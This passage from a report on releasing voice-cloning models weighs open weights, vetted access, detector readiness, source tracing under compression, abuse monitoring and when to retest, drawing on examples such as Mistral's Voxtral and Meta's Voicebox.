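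In March 2026, the French company Mistral tried a compromise with Voxtral TTS, a model that can imitate a speaker from as little as three seconds of audio (Liu, 2026, *Voxtral TTS*). It published the weights but left out the encoder that turns a voice sample into a form the model can use. vLLM's guide to running the model, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, notes that attempts to clone a voice with the public files fail. Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* lists 20 preset voices for people who download the model, and Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* adds that custom voices are available only through Mistral's own platform.

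This lets researchers and hobbyists use the model while Mistral keeps control of cloning, but the protection depends on how hard the missing part is to replace. A company that plans such a release should first ask skilled engineers to try to restore the cloning, then publish how much time and money they needed, but not the method. *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* (Bartlett, 2026) reports that Mistral went further in October and offered its next speech model, Voxtral Mini TTS 3, only as a hosted service. The motive may have been commercial rather than protective.

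Another compromise is to vet the people who download the weights. Genpio, which makes a multilingual cloning model, reviews each request by hand and turns down anyone who won't identify themselves or describe how they plan to use the model. It reserves the right to revoke approval, but that would not delete copies already downloaded, so this arrangement is closer to public weights than to a vetted service.

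A company can widen access later, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If the tests leave a lot of uncertainty, for instance because they covered only ten speakers, the company has good reason to start with the narrower release. However, vetting can delay people who need a clone before they lose their own voice.

### Do safeguards matter when cloning models are free?

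One objection to consent checks is that a fraudster who encounters one will download a different model. Alternatives are easy to find. Zyphra's *ZONOS3-Mini* is a free cloning model that works in 43 languages from a clip of five to ten seconds. *OmniVoice* covers more than 600 languages. Bartlett lists a compressed version of the small Qwen3-TTS model that takes up about 1.9 gigabytes and doesn't need a graphics card, so it could probably run on an ordinary laptop. *Open TTS Leaderboard* (darrowoflykos, eustlb and colleagues, September 2026) called the pace of open releases "incredible".

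Some of these models have licences that restrict commercial use, which will not trouble a criminal.

Hosted services are easier to use than models people run themselves, but the advantage is shrinking, since Zyphra's page supplies ready-made code and instructions for desktop programs. A fraudster can also get someone else to do the work, as Steve Kramer did for the fake Biden message. The extra difficulty may deter an impulsive offender, but it is a minor obstacle to an organised gang.

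Another reply is that the best commercial models sound better. This was a stronger argument a year ago. Pinggy's *best open source self hosted text to speech models* reports that Breeze TTS 2, whose weights became public in August 2026, ranked sixth of 100 models on the Speech Arena, a site that ranks speech generators. Its Elo score was 1,215, against 1,177 for ElevenLabs' flagship Eleven v3. Under the usual Elo formula, that 38-point lead means Breeze would win about 55% of comparisons between them, so the two are close. However, the ranking is for speech generation in general, and a model that people like to listen to is not always the best at imitating a particular person.

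A better reply is that misuse of a hosted service is easier to trace. The service can have a payment record, an account history and a copy of the request, while someone who runs a model at home leaves none of these with the developer. Strict controls may therefore backfire if they push fraudsters from services that keep records to software that doesn't. The fraud records described earlier don't show how many would switch. But a service with no controls helps people who would not have bothered to install anything, and then relies on catching them afterwards.

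Liability doesn't depend on what other companies release. Consumer Reports found that cloning products with minimal safeguards may break existing US consumer protection law. A company that let a customer clone a stranger's voice after ticking a box would struggle to defend itself by arguing that the customer could have used free software.

The objection is strongest against a claim that one company's safeguards will greatly reduce fraud overall. It is much weaker as a case for releasing a particular model without them, because that depends on what the model adds. Testers can measure this by putting the best free models through the same tests. In this invented example, the new model is hardly a better mimic than its free rival:

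| Test | New model | Best free model |
|---|---|---|
| Clones accepted by a speaker verifier | 64% | 61% |
| Clones accepted by the best detector, after a phone codec | 48% | 7% |

If the company published the weights, fraudsters would get slightly better at imitating voices but much better at avoiding detection. The sensible course would be to offer the model as a vetted service, help detector builders catch up, and test again. If the second figure fell to about 7%, and stayed there for altered versions of the model, the case against publishing would be much weaker.

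### Preparing detectors before release

That example depends on detectors being ready in time. Samples of the new model's output help only once detector builders have trained on them and delivered the update to banks and phone companies. If a company sends out samples on the day of release, its clones will be hardest to detect until those updates arrive. It could instead delay the release until, for example, three unrelated commercial detectors each accept fewer than 5% of the clones as real speech at their normal thresholds.

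Meta's Voicebox is the closest precedent. Meta withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse, but built a detector that it said was highly effective. King points out that releasing the code would have let people change the generator enough to evade that detector. A detector from the model's developer is useful, but banks would need it in the products they already run, and outsiders would need to test it.

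The samples should go to detector builders under an agreement rather than onto a public website. King warns that automatic collection can add any easily accessible dataset to the training data of large speech models. Later testers would then struggle to find clips that had not been used, even indirectly, to train a detector.

Training detectors early on a model's samples helps most against people who use the model unmodified. King calls their output readily detectable because it comes from a known model. He also cites experiments in which almost trivial changes to a generator, well within an undergraduate's ability, made some detectors fail on it even though they had trained on its output. He expects developers can make detectors robust to such changes. Someone who built a substantially new model would be harder to stop, but would need real expertise and perhaps a few thousand dollars of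 computing.

### Tracing a clip to its generator

When a fraudulent clip turns up, investigators will want to know what made it. Source tracing is the attempt to identify the generator from the sound alone, without a watermark. Wang and colleagues think it could help link fakes from a common source, hold someone to account, and encourage developers to make their tools harder to misuse. Even when nobody recognises the generator, a related test can help by checking whether the same system made two clips. For voice conversion, other researchers try to determine whether the same person was speaking behind two different cloned voices, which might link several frauds to one caller.

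*Anchoring the Unknown* (2026) gives each known generator a reference point in an embedding space. Training pulls that generator's clips towards its point and pushes other clips away, and the tracer assigns a new clip to the generator with the nearest point. On clean recordings, it was 99.76% accurate for known generators, and at a threshold that accepted 95% of their clips as known, it wrongly accepted only about 2% of clips from unknown generators.

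Compression can ruin this. Shi (2026), in *Clean Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Provenance Robustness*, trained tracers on top of existing speech encoders and then passed the test clips through MP3, Opus and two neural codecs. One task was to name the text-to-speech system, and the other was to name the neural codec behind the clip. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give every class equal weight:

| Encoder | Task | Clean score | Largest loss | Cause |
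|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | Name the speech system | 98 | 54 | MP3, 8 kilobits per second |
| W2V2-BERT | Name the speech system | 97 | 61 | Opus, 6 kilobits per second |
| WavLM | Name the codec | 92 | 70 | MP3, 8 kilobits per second |
| W2V2-BERT | Name the codec | 97 | 50 | MP3, 8 kilobits per second |

These tasks were easy, with only three to five possible answers at a time. The score in the third row fell to about 21, roughly what guessing among four answers would give. A smaller version of the method in *Anchoring the Unknown* lost up to 63 points, so a better classifier did not solve the problem.

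The worst cases involve harsh compression, and Shi found almost no loss under some of the milder conditions. The MP3 clips in ASVspoof 5 were encoded at 45 kilobits per second or more, but the dataset also included Opus at 6 kilobits per second, on the assumption that real speech might be compressed that way. Training on compressed clips helps detectors and may well help tracers, but Shi did not try it.

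For now, a source tracer's result on a phone recording is a lead rather than evidence against a company. The result is more useful if the company can check it against its own records. If the generator's weights are public, even a correct result identifies only the software, which anyone could have downloaded. Testers should therefore include source tracing in their grid of phone and compression conditions. The company should also decide before release who will answer investigators' requests.

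### Monitoring for abuse

Records help only if someone acts on them quickly. Kramer's operation, from script to last call, took place within a single weekend, so a service that reviews complaints only on weekdays would have missed it. Testers can measure the response time by staging a misuse with the company's permission, reporting it as an outsider would, and timing how long the voice then stays available.

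Besides the live checks on GPT-Live's conversations, OpenAI uses a separate monitoring system to look for abuse, measure how common it is, and support action against accounts. OpenAI gives no error rates for this system. A cloning service could watch for other signs of abuse, such as repeated failures at the consent check, many unrelated voices in one account, or scripts that mention bail money or urgent transfers.

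If only one generated clip in 10,000 is fraudulent, most of the clips an automatic monitor flags will come from honest customers, such as actors, novelists and fraud-awareness trainers. Closing an account on a single flag would punish many of them. The service could instead hold the flagged clip for a few minutes and ask the customer about it, and close an account only when there are several kinds of evidence against it.

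### When to test again

Test results also go out of date, sometimes because of a change that nobody at the company made. These events should prompt a retest:

| What has changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The company retrains the model, even slightly | Imitation and detectability |
| A new product, account type or tool can reach the model | Access controls and monitoring |
| The model accepts shorter samples or adds a language | Imitation, and consent checks for those speakers |
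| Another developer releases a better cloning model | Whether its clones pass the consent check |
| Phone or calling services adopt a new codec | Detection and the watermark |
| A detector's vendor updates it | Both error rates, and the threshold |
| Investigators confirm a fraud that used the model | The whole scenario, as the fraudster carried it out |

The almost trivial changes that King describes were enough to defeat some detectors, which supports including the first row even though it may look excessive. The second row follows a precedent from OpenAI, which will reassess GPT-Live's cybersecurity safeguards before it gives the models more tools. The fourth row is the easiest to overlook, because if better clones began to pass the consent check, the company would see only a rise in successful applications.

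Running every test after every change would take too long, so the team should keep a small fixed set of speakers, sentences and conditions that it can test in a day. A clear shift in those results would justify the full evaluation. The fixed set should never leave the company, since a detector trained on it would appear to improve. The team also needs to add new speakers and generators periodically, or it will end up measuring how well everyone has adapted to an old test.
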